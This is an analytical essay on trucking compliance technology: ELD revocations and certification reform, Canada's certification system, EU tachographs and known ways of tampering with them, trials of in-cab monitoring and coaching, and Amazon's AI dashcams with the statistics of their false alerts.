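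Two rounds of removals in 2026 show what a search of the existing list could find. In May, FMCSA revoked 12 devices. Overdrive's *FMCSA pulls another dozen ELDs from registry* reports that two of them, Dragon ELD and Action ELD, shared an address and ownership with Phoenix ELD, the seller in the Extra Mile court case. Addresses are among the few things providers have always had to supply, so FMCSA could have looked for this kind of link at any time. In July, it removed ten more devices. Overdrive reports that one came from the provider whose device was in the Terrell crash. FMCSA had revoked the device from the crash in November 2025, but the provider still had another on the list about eight months later.

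### Counting the revocations

Published totals of revoked devices disagree, partly because makers can withdraw a device themselves. Land Line once found 171 devices on the revoked list (the match with Ohr's figure is a coincidence). FMCSA had revoked 18 of them, and the makers had withdrawn the other 153. For 2025, FreightWaves' *Revoked ELDs up 62% so far in 2025* (2025) counted 34 revocations, compared with 21 in 2024. At about the same time, Bulk Transporter counted 62 new entries on the revoked list, a figure that probably includes withdrawals.

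By August 2026, Overdrive put the number of devices removed since January 2025 at 95. FMCSA removed more than that on November 12 alone. Most headlines gave the number as 133 and some as 121 because FMCSA revoked 121 devices and providers withdrew another 12, as Lockridge (2026) explains in *133 ELDs Revoked as ATA Pushes Certification Reform*.

None of these totals measures how many cheating devices left the road. Overdrive's *FMCSA decertifies 14 ELDs amid ongoing purge* reports that FMCSA revoked 18 devices from one maker, Gorilla Safety, within a year. Commenting on the first eight, the company said it had rebuilt its core product and stopped supporting some older devices in late 2024, after moving their users to other models. If so, FMCSA was partly removing products that nobody used any more. The number of trucks that had to switch recorders would be a better measure.

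The November batch does seem to have included real fraud. According to Lockridge, FMCSA alleged that some of the providers let carriers call a support line to erase driving time and create rest periods while the truck was moving, and that they uploaded false logs during roadside inspections. It also alleged that some of their logs had trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour. Such speeds appear when an editor shortens the driving time but leaves the distance alone. A truck that covers 650 miles at 55 miles an hour needs almost 12 hours, which is over the limit. If the editor cuts the driving time to five hours, the log shows 130 miles an hour and leaves the driver with six legal hours. A computer could flag such a log by dividing miles by hours, without any inspector looking at the truck, but it would miss logs where the editor had changed the distance to match.

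Carriers got 60 days, until about January 11, 2027, to replace the revoked devices. After that, their drivers risk an out-of-service order, according to FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026). Carriers face the same deadline whether they bought the device in good faith or to cheat.

FleetOwner's *FMCSA reinstates Forza ELD after temporary removal from approved device list* (2026) reports that FMCSA reinstated Forza ELD, one of the 121 devices, on November 18, six days after removing it, while more than 100 others stayed off the list. FMCSA had also reversed earlier removals quickly. TruckDriversUS's *Recently Revoked ELD Restored to FMCSA Approved List* reports that the agency revoked a device called DSGELOGS on January 13, 2026 and restored it two days later. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Reinstates Revoked Device to Registered ELD List*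 describes another device that returned about a week after FMCSA announced its removal in 2023.

These makers may have fixed a small fault quickly, or FMCSA may have made a mistake. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the agency seldom gives its reasons. A published test result would let a maker show that its product passes, or let FMCSA show why it fails.

Overdrive magazine's news page, *Electronic Logging Devices*, reports that 56 percent of 2026 revocations were linked to makers of several devices. That suggests FMCSA had started to remove related devices together, although it may only mean that such makers have more devices that could be revoked.

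### Independent certification, as in Canada

Four days after the mass revocation, the American Trucking Associations (ATA), the main trade body for US carriers, published a plan for reform. *How ATA Wants to Fix ELD Certification* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that the plan has six recommendations and that ATA thinks FMCSA could carry out three of them fairly quickly without new regulations. The central recommendation is to have independent bodies certify the devices, as in Canada. ATA also wants reviews to continue after certification, since software changes after it goes on sale (FleetOwner, *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud*, 2026).

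Ending self-certification has broad support. CVSA, the inspectors' body, had earlier joined ATA in calling for it, according to Transport Topics, and Ohr argues for it in *White-labeled and vulnerable*. Derek Barrs, the head of FMCSA, has made it a personal mission, Overdrive reports. Some supporters would profit from the change. Mark Hazelwood, who compares self-certification to "grading your own papers", chairs an ELD provider that would gain if US rules removed its cheaper competitors, as Lindic and Jaroslawski note. Large carriers also have a financial interest, because they lose business to fleets that run illegal hours.

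Canada adopted its ELD rule in 2019, after the US mandate had taken effect. A maker there must submit its device to a government-accredited certification body, which tests it against a national technical standard. One of these bodies, FPInnovations, is the parent of the PIT Group, which had offered voluntary tests to US makers. Lindic and Jaroslawski count 42 providers in Canada.

The US has 24 times as many providers as Canada but only about eight times as many people, so its bigger market explains all but roughly a factor of three. The cost of testing is a likely reason for the rest. Registering another copy of the same program costs very little in the United States, while in Canada each new product must be certified before anyone can sell it for compliance.

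That cost may matter more than the test itself, because it makes revocation more expensive for the seller. Suppose a dishonest seller charges 200 drivers $30 a week each, the price Logbook Hub quoted, and FMCSA revokes its device. If the seller can come back under a new name after one week, it loses $6,000. If it must wait three months for a laboratory, it loses about $78,000 in fees, pays for the test and probably loses many of its customers. The seller could still move its customers to another brand in the same family, so a certifier would also need to record which devices share software and recheck all of them when one turns out to be fraudulent.

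A laboratory would notice a device that fails to record the odometer, and could notice missing encryption. An arrangement to rewrite logs by phone is much harder to detect, because nothing illegal happens during the test. A maker can submit a clean version and change it afterwards, or give its support staff access to the database that the laboratory never sees. Volkswagen got diesel cars through official emissions tests for years with software that recognized when a test was under way. ATA's proposal for continuing reviews is therefore sensible, but surprise checks on devices already in trucks would be better.

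The low Canadian number also does not show that a smaller share of Canadian logs is false. With 42 providers, a single dishonest one could serve many trucks. A proper comparison of the two systems would require the share of false logs among trucks that inspectors picked at random in each country.

### The European tachograph

European trucks have carried recorders for much longer. The tachograph began as a clockwork instrument that scratched speed and driving time onto a paper disc, and the European Community made it compulsory in the 1970s. New trucks have had digital tachographs since 2006. The current law, Regulation 165/2014, covers the device, the people who install it and the officers who check it.

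A tachograph has two main parts. A motion sensor on the gearbox counts the turns of a wheel, and a recording unit in the cab stores the result. The sensor encrypts its communication with the unit so that nobody can simply feed in false signals along the cable. Each driver inserts a personal smart card at the start of the shift. The tachograph then saves the driver's activities on both the card and the recording unit, and an officer can compare the two.

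Before a manufacturer can sell a tachograph model, the model needs type approval from an authority in an EU member state. Approval requires three certificates. One confirms that the device functions as the rules require, another that it has passed a security evaluation, and the third that it works with other manufacturers' cards and equipment. A European Commission laboratory does the compatibility testing. Only a few manufacturers make tachographs.

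After the sale, an approved workshop installs the tachograph, calibrates it and seals the connections, and a workshop has to inspect it at least every two years. Member states must also take steps against conflicts of interest between workshops and haulage companies. Nobody in the US system has a comparable job, and a carrier can often fit an ELD itself by plugging it into the truck's diagnostic socket.

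The "smart" tachographs fitted in new trucks since June 2019 also record the truck's position by satellite. As a truck passes, officers at the roadside can read by radio whether the sensor has reported a fault, whether the power has been cut, whether someone has tried to breach the security, and whether the truck is moving without a valid driver card. The latest version also transmits driving time. Officers use these data to decide which trucks to stop. Regulation 165/2014 does not allow automatic fines based on the radio signal alone, so someone still has to examine the truck.

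### Magnets and borrowed cards

Drivers and haulage companies have also found ways round the tachograph. In the best-known method, someone fixes a strong magnet next to the sensor on the gearbox. The sensor stops registering the turning wheel, and the tachograph records a rest while the truck is moving. The encryption doesn't prevent this, because the sensor encrypts the false information that the truck is standing still.

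In 2009 the Commission changed the specifications in response to such methods. From 2012, new tachographs had to compare the sensor's signal with an independent source of information about the truck's movement, and the sensor had to resist or detect magnetic fields. The satellite receiver in the smart tachograph provides another comparison. Cheats have adapted with altered sensors and hidden electronics that the driver can switch on from the cab. These usually need a mechanic, and sometimes a dishonest workshop.

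A simpler method needs no technical skill. A driver who has run out of hours swaps their own card for someone else's, which produces the European version of a ghost log. National authorities are supposed to issue only one card per driver and to check with other countries first, but this can't prevent a colleague or relative from lending theirs.

An expensive, sealed and officially tested device has not ended cheating, but it has changed what cheating involves. A magnet, a broken seal or a stranger's card works for only one truck, and an officer who searches that truck can find it and keep it as evidence. A log-editing office on another continent can serve hundreds of trucks and leaves nothing in the cab. The difference is probably due mainly to where the record is kept. A European officer can read the original data from the recording unit and the driver's card, which the manufacturer's staff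 have no ordinary way to rewrite. With many ELDs, the inspector sees what the seller's software produces, so the seller's honesty matters much more.

### Differences outside the device

Europe's advantages do not all come from the tachograph, and European drivers do not necessarily keep to their hours better. EU countries must check at least 3 percent of drivers' working days, both at the roadside and at company offices, whereas some American drivers seldom meet an inspector. EU law also restricts the pay arrangements that Levy blames for the cheating. Regulation 561/2006 bars haulage companies from paying drivers by distance or speed of delivery if the payment endangers road safety or encourages them to break the rules. That wording leaves room for argument, and some companies surely ignore the rule, but US law has no such restriction for truckers. If false records turned out to be rarer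 in Europe, the pay rule and the inspections could explain the difference as easily as the seals could.

Even without that comparison, there is a case for independent testing. Under self-certification, the US list included devices that did not record what the law requires, and an outside laboratory would have caught at least the obvious failures. It is much less certain that testing would also have stopped the log-editing services. That depends on whether the new rules would remove the seller's control over the original record.

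CVSA could reduce the uncertainty with little extra effort, because its annual Roadcheck campaign already covers both the United States and Canada. If it published tampering orders per inspection for each country and each family of devices, researchers could see whether devices that passed a Canadian test have lower rates. Differences in inspectors' training would make the comparison less reliable, but they would be unlikely to explain a large gap between two devices inspected by the same officers.

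## Field trials of in-cab monitoring with and without coaching

An ELD records how long a driver has driven but not how safely, so it misses the kind of unsafe driving that rose at small carriers after the mandate. Carriers can also monitor the driving itself, with cameras or motion sensors in the cab. Drivers may then behave better because they know a device is recording, because a light or a voice warns them, or because a supervisor reviews the recording with them afterwards. Carriers usually buy the recording, warnings and coaching as one package, which makes it hard to tell which part works.

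In the best-designed trial, warning lights combined with coaching reduced risky driving more than the lights alone did. The main trials recorded too few crashes to show whether in-cab monitoring, with or without coaching, prevents them.

### Video and coaching at two carriers

Hickman and Hanowski (2011) reported in *Use of a video monitoring approach to reduce at-risk driving behaviors* that video monitoring with coaching reduced risky driving at one long-haul and one short-haul carrier. Their full account of the test is in FMCSA's *Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System* (2010).

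Each carrier fitted 50 trucks with a recorder that filmed the road and the driver's face. When the truck braked, swerved or jolted hard enough, the recorder saved the eight seconds before and the four seconds after. Staff at DriveCam, the company that sold the system, watched the clips, discarded false alarms such as those caused by potholes, and scored the rest. For the first four weeks drivers got no feedback, and managers could not see the clips unless there was a crash. For the next 13 weeks a light flashed whenever the recorder saved a clip, and managers were told to review the more serious clips with the driver.

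Risky events fell from 1.9 to 1.2 per 10,000 miles (38 percent) among the 36 drivers who completed the test at the long-haul carrier, and from 4.0 to 1.9 (52 percent) among the 41 at the short-haul carrier. The statistical support for these falls is weak. The reported p-values of 0.046 and 0.03 evidently come from one-sided tests, which allow only for an improvement. Two-sided tests would give about 0.09 and 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. There was also no control group.

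Oddly, the bigger fall came at the short-haul carrier, which hardly coached its drivers. Of 14 drivers there who answered a questionnaire after a coaching session, only one said the manager had shown them the video, compared with eight of ten at the long-haul carrier. The short-haul managers mostly sent every driver the same message, such as a reminder to wear a seat belt. Hickman and Hanowski concluded that these messages, plus the drivers' knowledge that they were being monitored, were apparently enough to produce the fall.

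Blocked cameras may explain the fall in risky events at the short-haul carrier. Drivers there distrusted the program, and some covered the lens that faced them. The system logged two clips with a blocked view in the first four weeks and 276 in the next 13. In those clips, analysts could still see a truck following too closely, but not an unfastened belt or a phone. At the original rate, these drivers would have had about 246 risky events during the coaching phase, and the analysts counted 117. If roughly half of the blocked clips hid an event the analysts would otherwise have counted, the rate of risky events did not fall.

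The types of event fit this explanation. Events with an unbelted driver fell from 3.0 to 0.5 per 10,000 miles, while events in which the driver followed too closely rose from 0.3 to 0.7. Some drivers surely did fasten their belts, since managers had sent them messages telling them to. But the entire fall was in unbelted driving, which a covered lens would hide, and Hickman and Hanowski acknowledge that the sabotage casts doubt on this carrier's results.

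The long-haul carrier had few blocked clips and did more real coaching, so it offers a better test. Events fell by 42 percent among the 13 drivers who watched a clip with their manager and by 34 percent among the 23 who did not. The researchers stress that only the coached group's decline was statistically significant. But in absolute terms the two groups improved by almost the same amount, 0.70 and 0.72 events per 10,000 miles. Severe events fell much more among the coached drivers, but the carrier had only 16 in the whole test. These figures do not show that coaching added much to the rest of the package.

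### Warning lights with and without a supervisor

Bell, Taylor and colleagues (2016) separated monitoring from coaching more carefully in a later trial, *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors*. The researchers, mainly from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research agency for workplace safety, followed 315 vehicles at 20 sites of two companies from 2012 to 2014. One company delivered goods locally in box trucks, and the other sent technicians to oil and gas sites in pickups.

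Every vehicle had cameras throughout. After a baseline period without individual feedback, some sites got warning lights first and coaching later, and others got them in the reverse order. The lights stayed on during the coaching period. Control sites got neither. In a final period, all individual feedback stopped.

The table shows the share of clips with seriously risky driving, such as texting or running a stop sign, and the share with an unfastened seat belt. The "lights only" column covers the sites that had not yet received coaching. The researchers combined the two middle periods for the control sites, so the same figure appears in both columns.

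| Clips showing | Sites | Baseline | Lights only | Lights and coaching | After feedback ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious risk | Feedback | 10.5% | 7.5% | 6.0% | 4.8% |
| Serious risk | Control | 12.6% | 9.8% | 9.8% | 10.6% |
| Unfastened belt | Feedback | 21.3% | 19.4% | 14.2% | 14.9% |
| Unfastened belt | Control | 31.2% | 40.1% | 40.1% | 25.3% |

Serious risk also declined at the control sites, so feedback can't account for all of the improvement at the feedback sites. Bell and colleagues allowed for this with odds ratios. At the feedback sites, the odds that a clip showed serious risk fell during coaching to 54 percent of their baseline level, compared with 76 percent at the control sites. Dividing 54 by 76 gives an odds ratio of about 0.7, where 1 would mean that feedback made no difference.

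The published ratio of 0.52 is a larger effect than the raw counts give, presumably because the statistical model weights the groups of sites differently. The 95 percent confidence interval is 0.33 to 0.82, so some benefit is likely but its size is uncertain.

Lights alone had a ratio of 0.86 compared with the control sites (interval 0.51 to 1.43), so they might have helped considerably or done nothing. The direct comparison of lights with coaching against lights alone is more informative. It gave a ratio of 0.61 (interval 0.43 to 0.86), which is the best evidence from any of these trials that a supervisor's involvement matters.

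The trial is a slightly unfair test of the lights, which reacted to harsh maneuvers and could not detect a phone or an unfastened belt. Bell and colleagues suggest that the lights might do better if researchers looked only at maneuvers. For unbelted driving, coaching had an odds ratio of 0.18 compared with the control sites, but part of that difference arose because unbelted driving became more common at the control sites, for no stated reason.

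Supervisors did not normally see the clips outside the coaching period, so coaching also meant that a driver's boss was now looking at them. Of the 292 drivers with at least one serious clip in the coaching period, 258 had a session on record, but the researchers did not know what was said or whether a driver risked any penalty. A driver might improve because of good advice or fear for their job, and the trial cannot separate the two. It also cannot measure the effect of being recorded, because the cameras were already running during the baseline.

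The design has other weaknesses. The researchers randomized the 13 oil and gas sites but not the seven trucking sites, and local deliveries differ from weeks on the road. They also dropped 16 percent of the clips because something obstructed a camera's view. They attribute this mainly to misaligned cameras, but if drivers blocked more cameras during coaching, as they did at the short-haul carrier Hickman and Hanowski studied, the results would overstate the benefit of coaching.

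### After the feedback ended

Serious risk at the feedback sites was lowest after the lights and coaching had stopped. A change of habit could explain this. A general trend is less likely, because the control sites did not improve in the same way. In the final period, however, the feedback sites' improvement in seat-belt use was no longer clearly greater than the control sites'.

A nine-month test by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute had a similar result. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that it covered 116 vehicles and 354 drivers at seven fleets, and that high-severity events fell by 64 percent at one fleet and 37 percent at another during monitoring and coaching. Truck Drivers US's *How effective are in cab monitoring and coaching systems* reports that in the two months after the institute removed the system, the reductions at these two fleets were 73 and 69 percent.

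Those figures are hard to interpret without data from the other five fleets. About 95 percent of the recorded events were of low severity, so there may have been few enough high-severity events for the counts to vary a lot by chance. Removing a useful monitor is also unlikely to have made driving safer. The drivers probably kept their new habits, and something else, possibly luck, accounts for the further drop.

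### A spoken warning, checked by separate cameras

In the trials by Hickman and Hanowski and by Bell and colleagues, the monitoring system that gave drivers feedback also supplied the data on whether they had improved. *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration's Advanced System Testing* (2016) describes a test in which Virginia Tech researchers fitted their own cameras and sensors to the trucks as a separate check. The monitoring device, waySmart, had no camera. It tracked speed, seat-belt use and harsh maneuvers, and gave the driver spoken alerts when something was wrong.

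The main analysis covers 17 drivers at one fleet, who drove about 1.2 million miles. The device recorded violations silently for two months, then warned drivers aloud for the next four, while managers received weekly reports to use in coaching. If a driver exceeded the speed limit by 5 miles an hour or more, a voice told them to check their speed. The device recorded a violation only if the driver had not slowed down within 15 seconds.

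Speeding violations recorded by the device fell from 29.0 to 14.7 per 1,000 miles, and seat-belt violations fell from 11.1 to 3.4. But the rate of safety-critical events, which the researchers measured with their own equipment, barely changed, from 2.7 per 10,000 miles before the warnings to 2.6 afterwards. These events included crashes, near-crashes, curb strikes and drifting out of the lane.

With 17 drivers, the test could easily have missed a worthwhile improvement. Events that were the truck driver's fault, excluding curb strikes, fell from 1.4 to 1.1 per 10,000 miles. The published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval for this change that runs from a fall of about half to a rise of about 10 percent.

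There are good reasons the device's count could fall so much further than the count of dangerous events. About 85 percent of the seat-belt violations the researchers sampled happened in parking lots, mostly at under 15 miles an hour. Buckling up before leaving the lot is sensible and lowers the device's count, but it does not prevent a near-crash on the highway.

The 15-second grace period is a bigger problem. Once the voice was on, it prompted speeding drivers to slow down before the violation counted, which it had not done in the silent months. Drivers could therefore exceed the limit just as often as before and collect far fewer violations. The device also recorded a long stretch of speeding as a single violation. A driver who stayed 10 miles an hour over the limit for an hour would have one violation, while one who slowed down and sped up again six times could have six.

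The improvement in speeding also faded. Violations fell to 11.3 per 1,000 miles in the seventh and eighth weeks but rose to 22.6 by the seventeenth and eighteenth. The researchers describe this as a return to near the baseline and link it to managers having largely stopped coaching. But only seven drivers had data that late in the test, and their violation rate was still about 28 percent below their own baseline average of 31.3.

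The voice warnings stayed on throughout, so the rebound suggests that warnings alone did not keep drivers' speed down. Seat-belt violations stayed low as the coaching lapsed, possibly because fastening a belt takes two seconds, while slowing down makes every trip longer.

### When the monitor scores its own effect

When a device records only harsh maneuvers, phone use can appear to the carrier to fall even though drivers are on the phone as much as ever. The seller in the NIOSH trial had found that drivers learn to "drive softer", braking and turning gently enough not to trigger the camera. Suppose a driver holds a phone 10 percent of the time and brakes hard 100 times a month. The camera will catch the phone about ten times. If the driver learns to brake more gently and triggers the camera only 50 times, it will catch the phone about five times.

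Gentler braking may itself be an improvement. Driessen et al. (2023), in *Predicting damage incidents, fines, and fuel consumption from truck driver data*, studied 180 truck drivers over two years and found that harsh braking per hour predicted both traffic fines and damage to vehicles. But that result compares drivers with one another, so it doesn't show that lowering a driver's count makes that driver safer. A driver can avoid a hard-braking event by leaving more room ahead, but also by going through a yellow light, which would be gaming the count.

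The seller in the NIOSH trial normally made the trigger more sensitive as driving became gentler, to keep the number of clips steady. This gives supervisors material for coaching, but it makes changes in driving harder to measure. Bell and colleagues therefore had the seller set a second, more sensitive trigger and leave it unchanged. The system picked one of the resulting clips at random per vehicle per day, and the researchers measured the share of those clips that showed risky behavior.

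In the phone example, that share would stay at 10 percent however gently the driver braked, so this method removes much of the distortion. Some remains because a driver who puts the phone down only in situations likely to trigger the camera would still look better than they are. The seller's staff also coded the clips, as DriveCam's staff had for Hickman and Hanowski.

AI dashcams raise a similar issue because what counts as an event depends on software that the seller can update. If a carrier switches to a camera that misses more unsafe behavior, its drivers will appear to improve even if they drive the same way. Tests such as *AI Dash Cam Performance Benchmark Testing* (2023), which compared how well three products catch unsafe behavior, are useful for spotting such differences.

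Sellers have also had other ties to the research. For the 2010 test, FMCSA's researchers asked sellers to supply at least 100 recorders for free, install them, process the video and find two willing fleets. DriveCam was the only company to apply. FMCSA's *Performance Assessment of an Onboard Monitoring System for CMV Drivers* (2016) describes a larger field test of lights with coaching. The device planned for that test came from Transecurity, which Heavy Duty Trucking describes as a commercial spin-off of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, created by a team under the institute's director. These ties don't show that anyone distorted the results, but they are a reason to give extra weight to the waySmart test, where the researchers had their own cameras.

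Some newer experiments use a phone to measure driving. *Nudging Drivers to Safety* (Choudhary, Shunko and colleagues, 2019) reports a field experiment that used the phone's motion sensors. AAA Foundation's *A Randomized Field Trial of Smartphone-Based Feedback Designed to Encourage Safe Driving* (2025) compares focused goals and goals that drivers chose themselves with the standard messages from usage-based insurance. Randomizing individual drivers makes for a much cleaner comparison than most of the truck trials had. But the AAA Foundation studied ordinary motorists, who have no dispatcher or delivery appointments, so its results would not transfer directly to truckers. A phone can also miss some driving data, such as a trip when the driver leaves it at home.

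### Whether crashes fall

Hickman and Hanowski's two carriers had seven collisions during the test, three before feedback began and four after. The waySmart test also had seven crashes, three before and four after. Bell and colleagues left collisions out of their analysis because the seller, fearing legal liability, did not score them.

A before-and-after comparison needs roughly 350 crashes in the first period to have a good chance of detecting a 20 percent fall in crashes, but the trucks in Hickman and Hanowski's study had seven collisions in 2.2 million miles. At that rate, recording 350 would take more than 110 million miles, or a year's driving by over a thousand long-haul trucks, and the study would need about as many miles again after the cameras were installed. FMCSA has acknowledged that the estimated benefits of video monitoring and similar technologies rest on tests with 50 to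 150 trucks each and on anecdotes from fleets.

Some sources report larger drops in crashes, but without a proper comparison. NSTSCE, a truck safety research center at Virginia Tech, published case studies of carriers that had improved their safety records. One cut its rate of reportable crashes by 31.7 percent after adopting video monitoring with coaching, but its other main strategies included automatic emergency braking, lane-departure warnings and stricter hiring. Another cut its rate by 19.5 percent and mainly credited training and automatic braking. MWSmag's *Telematics report shows path to safer, more cost effective fleets* repeats a claim from the device seller Samsara and the City of Denver that major crashes fell by 60 percent across 1,900 vehicles within a year.

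Carriers often look for new safety equipment after a bad year, which can make almost any purchase look effective. Suppose a carrier that averages 10 crashes a year has 15 in one year through bad luck. It installs cameras and has 10 the next year. Crashes have fallen by a third, but the cameras may not have caused the drop.

A study that ATRI opened in June 2026 could at least solve the problem of size. Lockridge (2026), in *ATRI Wants Motor Carriers for Driver-Facing Camera Study*, reports that the institute was recruiting carriers to provide safety figures from before and after they adopted driver-facing cameras. ATRI's 2023 report on the cameras dealt largely with drivers' opinions. According to FleetOwner's *ATRI launches study to assess safety benefits of driver-facing cameras* (2026), ATRI is now looking for statistical relationships between in-cab monitoring and safety outcomes. The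 study was just starting and had no results yet.

If enough large carriers take part, ATRI could collect data on far more crashes than any of the field trials did. But a before-and-after comparison would still be open to the bad-year problem, and carriers that are pleased with their cameras are more likely to volunteer than carriers that removed them. ATRI could reduce the bad-year problem by collecting crash and mileage data for each truck over several years. Large fleets rarely install cameras in every truck at once, so trucks still waiting for one could serve as the comparison group. To learn whether coaching affects crashes, ATRI would also need to know which drivers actually met with a supervisor, and how often.

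## AI cameras in Amazon's delivery vans

A carrier can also tie payments to what a camera records, which the field trials did not test. The best-documented case is Amazon's delivery vans in the United States. Their drivers work local routes rather than long hauls, in shifts of about 10 hours. They may stop dozens of times in one neighborhood, and they earn an hourly wage. AI cameras have scored their driving since 2021, and the scores affect what the drivers and their employers earn.

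Amazon's van drivers work for small contractors, which Amazon calls delivery service partners. Vice's *Amazon’s AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn’t Make* (2021) put the number of contractors at 2,000, with 115,000 drivers in the United States. *Amazon Drives Low Wages* (Schneider, Weil and colleagues, 2025) describes how Amazon sets the contractors' prices and delivery standards, decides where their vans go, and leases them the vans. Devices in the vans let Amazon supervise drivers closely while the contractor remains their legal employer.

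Schneider and colleagues also surveyed 279 Amazon delivery workers and about 3,000 at UPS and FedEx between 2020 and 2024. About 75 percent of the Amazon workers said their employer used technology to monitor the quality of their work a great deal, compared with 60 percent at UPS and 55 percent at FedEx. About 60 percent of the Amazon workers had a leaderboard at work, twice the share at FedEx. The team recruited people through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, and the Amazon group includes freelancers who deliver in their own cars, so these figures only roughly describe working conditions in the camera-equipped vans.

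### What the cameras record

Amazon announced the cameras in February 2021. They come from Netradyne, a Californian company. The BBC's *Amazon faces spying claims over AI cameras in vans* describes a unit with four lenses, one facing the driver, one the road and two the sides. It records constantly but uploads footage only when the software detects one of 16 actions, such as hard braking, distraction or drowsiness. For some of these, a voice also warns the driver.

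By September 2021 more than half of the US vans had the cameras, and drivers had to sign a form consenting to the collection of their biometric data. Amazon later brought cameras to Britain. Engadget reported that those cameras do not record sound or let anyone watch a driver live. GeekWire reported that Amazon's privacy policy allowed the use of footage in employment decisions.

### From an event to a bonus

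Each detection counts as an "event". Amazon gives every driver a weekly rating, from "poor" to "fantastic", based on these events and other measures. It also gives each contractor a scorecard that combines its drivers' results, and safety and compliance make up 40 percent of the contractor's score. Internal documents that Vice obtained in 2021 give the definitions and the levels a contractor needed for a "fantastic" score:

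| Measure | What counts as an event | Level for "fantastic" |
|---|---|---|
| Following distance | Being 0.6 seconds or less behind the vehicle in front | 5 or fewer per 100 trips |
| Distraction | Looking down, looking at a phone or talking on one | Fewer than 5 per 100 routes |
| Signs and signals | Not stopping fully at a stop sign, making an illegal U-turn, or running a red light (which counts as 10 events) | 50 or fewer per 100 trips |

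A contractor with 20 drivers who each work five shifts makes 100 trips a week. Its drivers can therefore have at most five following-distance events in total, or one for every 20 shifts. At 30 miles an hour, 0.6 seconds is a gap of about 26 feet, and in city traffic another driver can easily create a gap that short by changing lanes.

According to Vice, a "fantastic" score could earn a contractor an extra 15 cents per package, or $3,000 a week on 20,000 packages. The owner of a contractor in Washington state said a company could not survive without the bonus. Some contractors passed this pressure on to drivers. In a text message that a driver posted on Reddit, one owner warned the team that any driver with a single event would lose their bonus. The owner had just watched about a dozen clips of someone without a seat belt.

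Contractors can dispute an event through an automated portal, and Amazon told Vice that its employees manually review every appeal. A driver usually has to persuade the contractor to file an appeal. Four drivers and the Washington owner said that winning one was impossible under most circumstances. The owner thought appealing was futile because there were so many events to review and so little chance of overturning one. A driver said that when his company asked Amazon for the pictures behind his events, it got no reply. These accounts don't contradict Amazon's, because manually reviewing every appeal does little for drivers whose employers don't file any.

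### Alerts that drivers dispute

Some alerts occurred because the camera misidentified what it saw. An Oklahoma driver told Vice that the camera mistook yield signs for stop signs and, a few times, reported a stop sign on a dirt road that had none. In *Amazon driver breaks down the A.I. system watching workers for safety violations* (Royle, 2023), a driver describes a colleague who got a violation for using a phone when he scratched his beard, and who disputed it.

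In other cases the camera measured correctly, but the system attributed the fault to the wrong driver. Drivers in Los Angeles and Alabama got following-distance events when other cars cut in front of them and left too short a gap. Better image recognition would not solve this unless the software also worked out who had closed the gap.

Drivers also objected to some of the rules, even when the cameras applied them correctly. The driver in Royle's article said she had to pull over to drink coffee because drinking at the wheel counted as distraction, even though it is legal.

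The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), founded by the former Google researcher Timnit Gebru, collected similar stories for its 2025 report *Driven Down*. According to the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, the report draws on in-depth interviews and the experience of its co-author Adrienne Williams, who used to drive for Amazon. Wilkins retells several of the interviews in *Amazon Tells Driver to Keep Delivering Packages Amid Raging Wildfire*. One driver, whom DAIR calls Johnny, said he lost his job after the seat-belt sensors failed across his contractor's vans and his van reported seven violations while he was wearing his belt. He said the contractor had already told Amazon about the fault.

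Vice interviewed only six drivers and one contractor for its main account of the cameras, and DAIR is openly critical of Amazon. But drivers in different states described the same errors, which is good evidence that those errors happen. The interviews can't show what share of alerts is wrong.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a camera that is nearly always right can produce mostly wrong alerts if real violations are rare. Suppose that a driver passes through 200 situations that the camera has to judge, and commits a violation in 2 of them. The camera catches 95 percent of real violations and misfires in 2 percent of the other situations. The expected number of alerts is

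2 × 0.95 + 198 × 0.02 = 1.9 + 3.96 ≈ 5.9

Only about a third of these roughly six alerts (1.9) are right, yet the camera has judged 98 percent of the 200 situations correctly. A driver could therefore be right to complain that most of the alerts were wrong, even if the seller truthfully advertised the camera as 98 percent accurate.

The share of alerts that are right depends heavily on how often the driver breaks the rule. If the driver committed 20 violations in the 200 situations, about 84 percent of the alerts would be right, compared with 19 percent if the driver committed only one. Careful drivers therefore get fewer alerts, but a larger share of theirs are wrong. The same camera may be reliable for a common violation, such as leaving a seat belt off between stops, and unreliable for a rare one.

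Netradyne (2026) claims "~99% alert accuracy" in an announcement, with a note that results may vary. If this means that 99 percent of alerts are right, the figure is impressive, because the camera in the example could misfire in only about one of every 10,000 harmless situations. If it means that the camera judges 99 percent of all situations correctly, half of the alerts could still be wrong. To settle this, Netradyne would have to publish, for each type of event, how many alerts independent reviewers had checked and how many they had rejected.

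If a human reviewer removed 90 percent of the false alerts in the example and kept all the real ones, the share of correct alerts would rise from 33 to 83 percent. According to Work Truck, Netradyne's competitor Motive filters its events with AI and some human review before managers see them.

### What wrong penalties do to the incentive

A penalty deters a violation only to the extent that the driver can avoid the penalty by complying. In the example, the chance of an alert is 95 percent if the driver breaks the rule and 2 percent otherwise. If each alert costs the driver $10, breaking the rule costs $9.30 more on average than complying. The false alerts are annoying and unfair, but they barely weaken the incentive.

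That changes if a single event cancels the whole bonus, as in the owner's text message. Suppose the bonus is $100 a week and the driver passes through the 200 situations in a week. A driver who commits no violations has a 0.98²⁰⁰ chance of avoiding a false alert, or about 1.8 percent, so the expected bonus is about $1.80. If the camera gave a false alert in one of every 1,000 harmless situations instead of one in 50, the expected bonus would be about $82.

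Amazon's limits for contractors were more forgiving, but they can fail in a similar way. Once false alerts use up the week's allowance, more careful driving can't restore the top score until the next week.

Alerts set off by a safe action do more damage than random ones because they can discourage that action. The Alabama driver said he got a distraction event for checking his mirrors before changing lanes. Another driver, whom DAIR calls Pablo, braked hard when a truck came toward him in his own lane. His manager cleared him based on the video, but a separate phone app that scored his braking lowered his score from 850 to about 650. He said that next time he was "just gonna crash" to keep his score. He was presumably being sarcastic, and drivers have much stronger reasons than a score to avoid a head-on collision. Alerts are more likely to discourage mirror checks, because skipping one usually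 has no immediate consequence.

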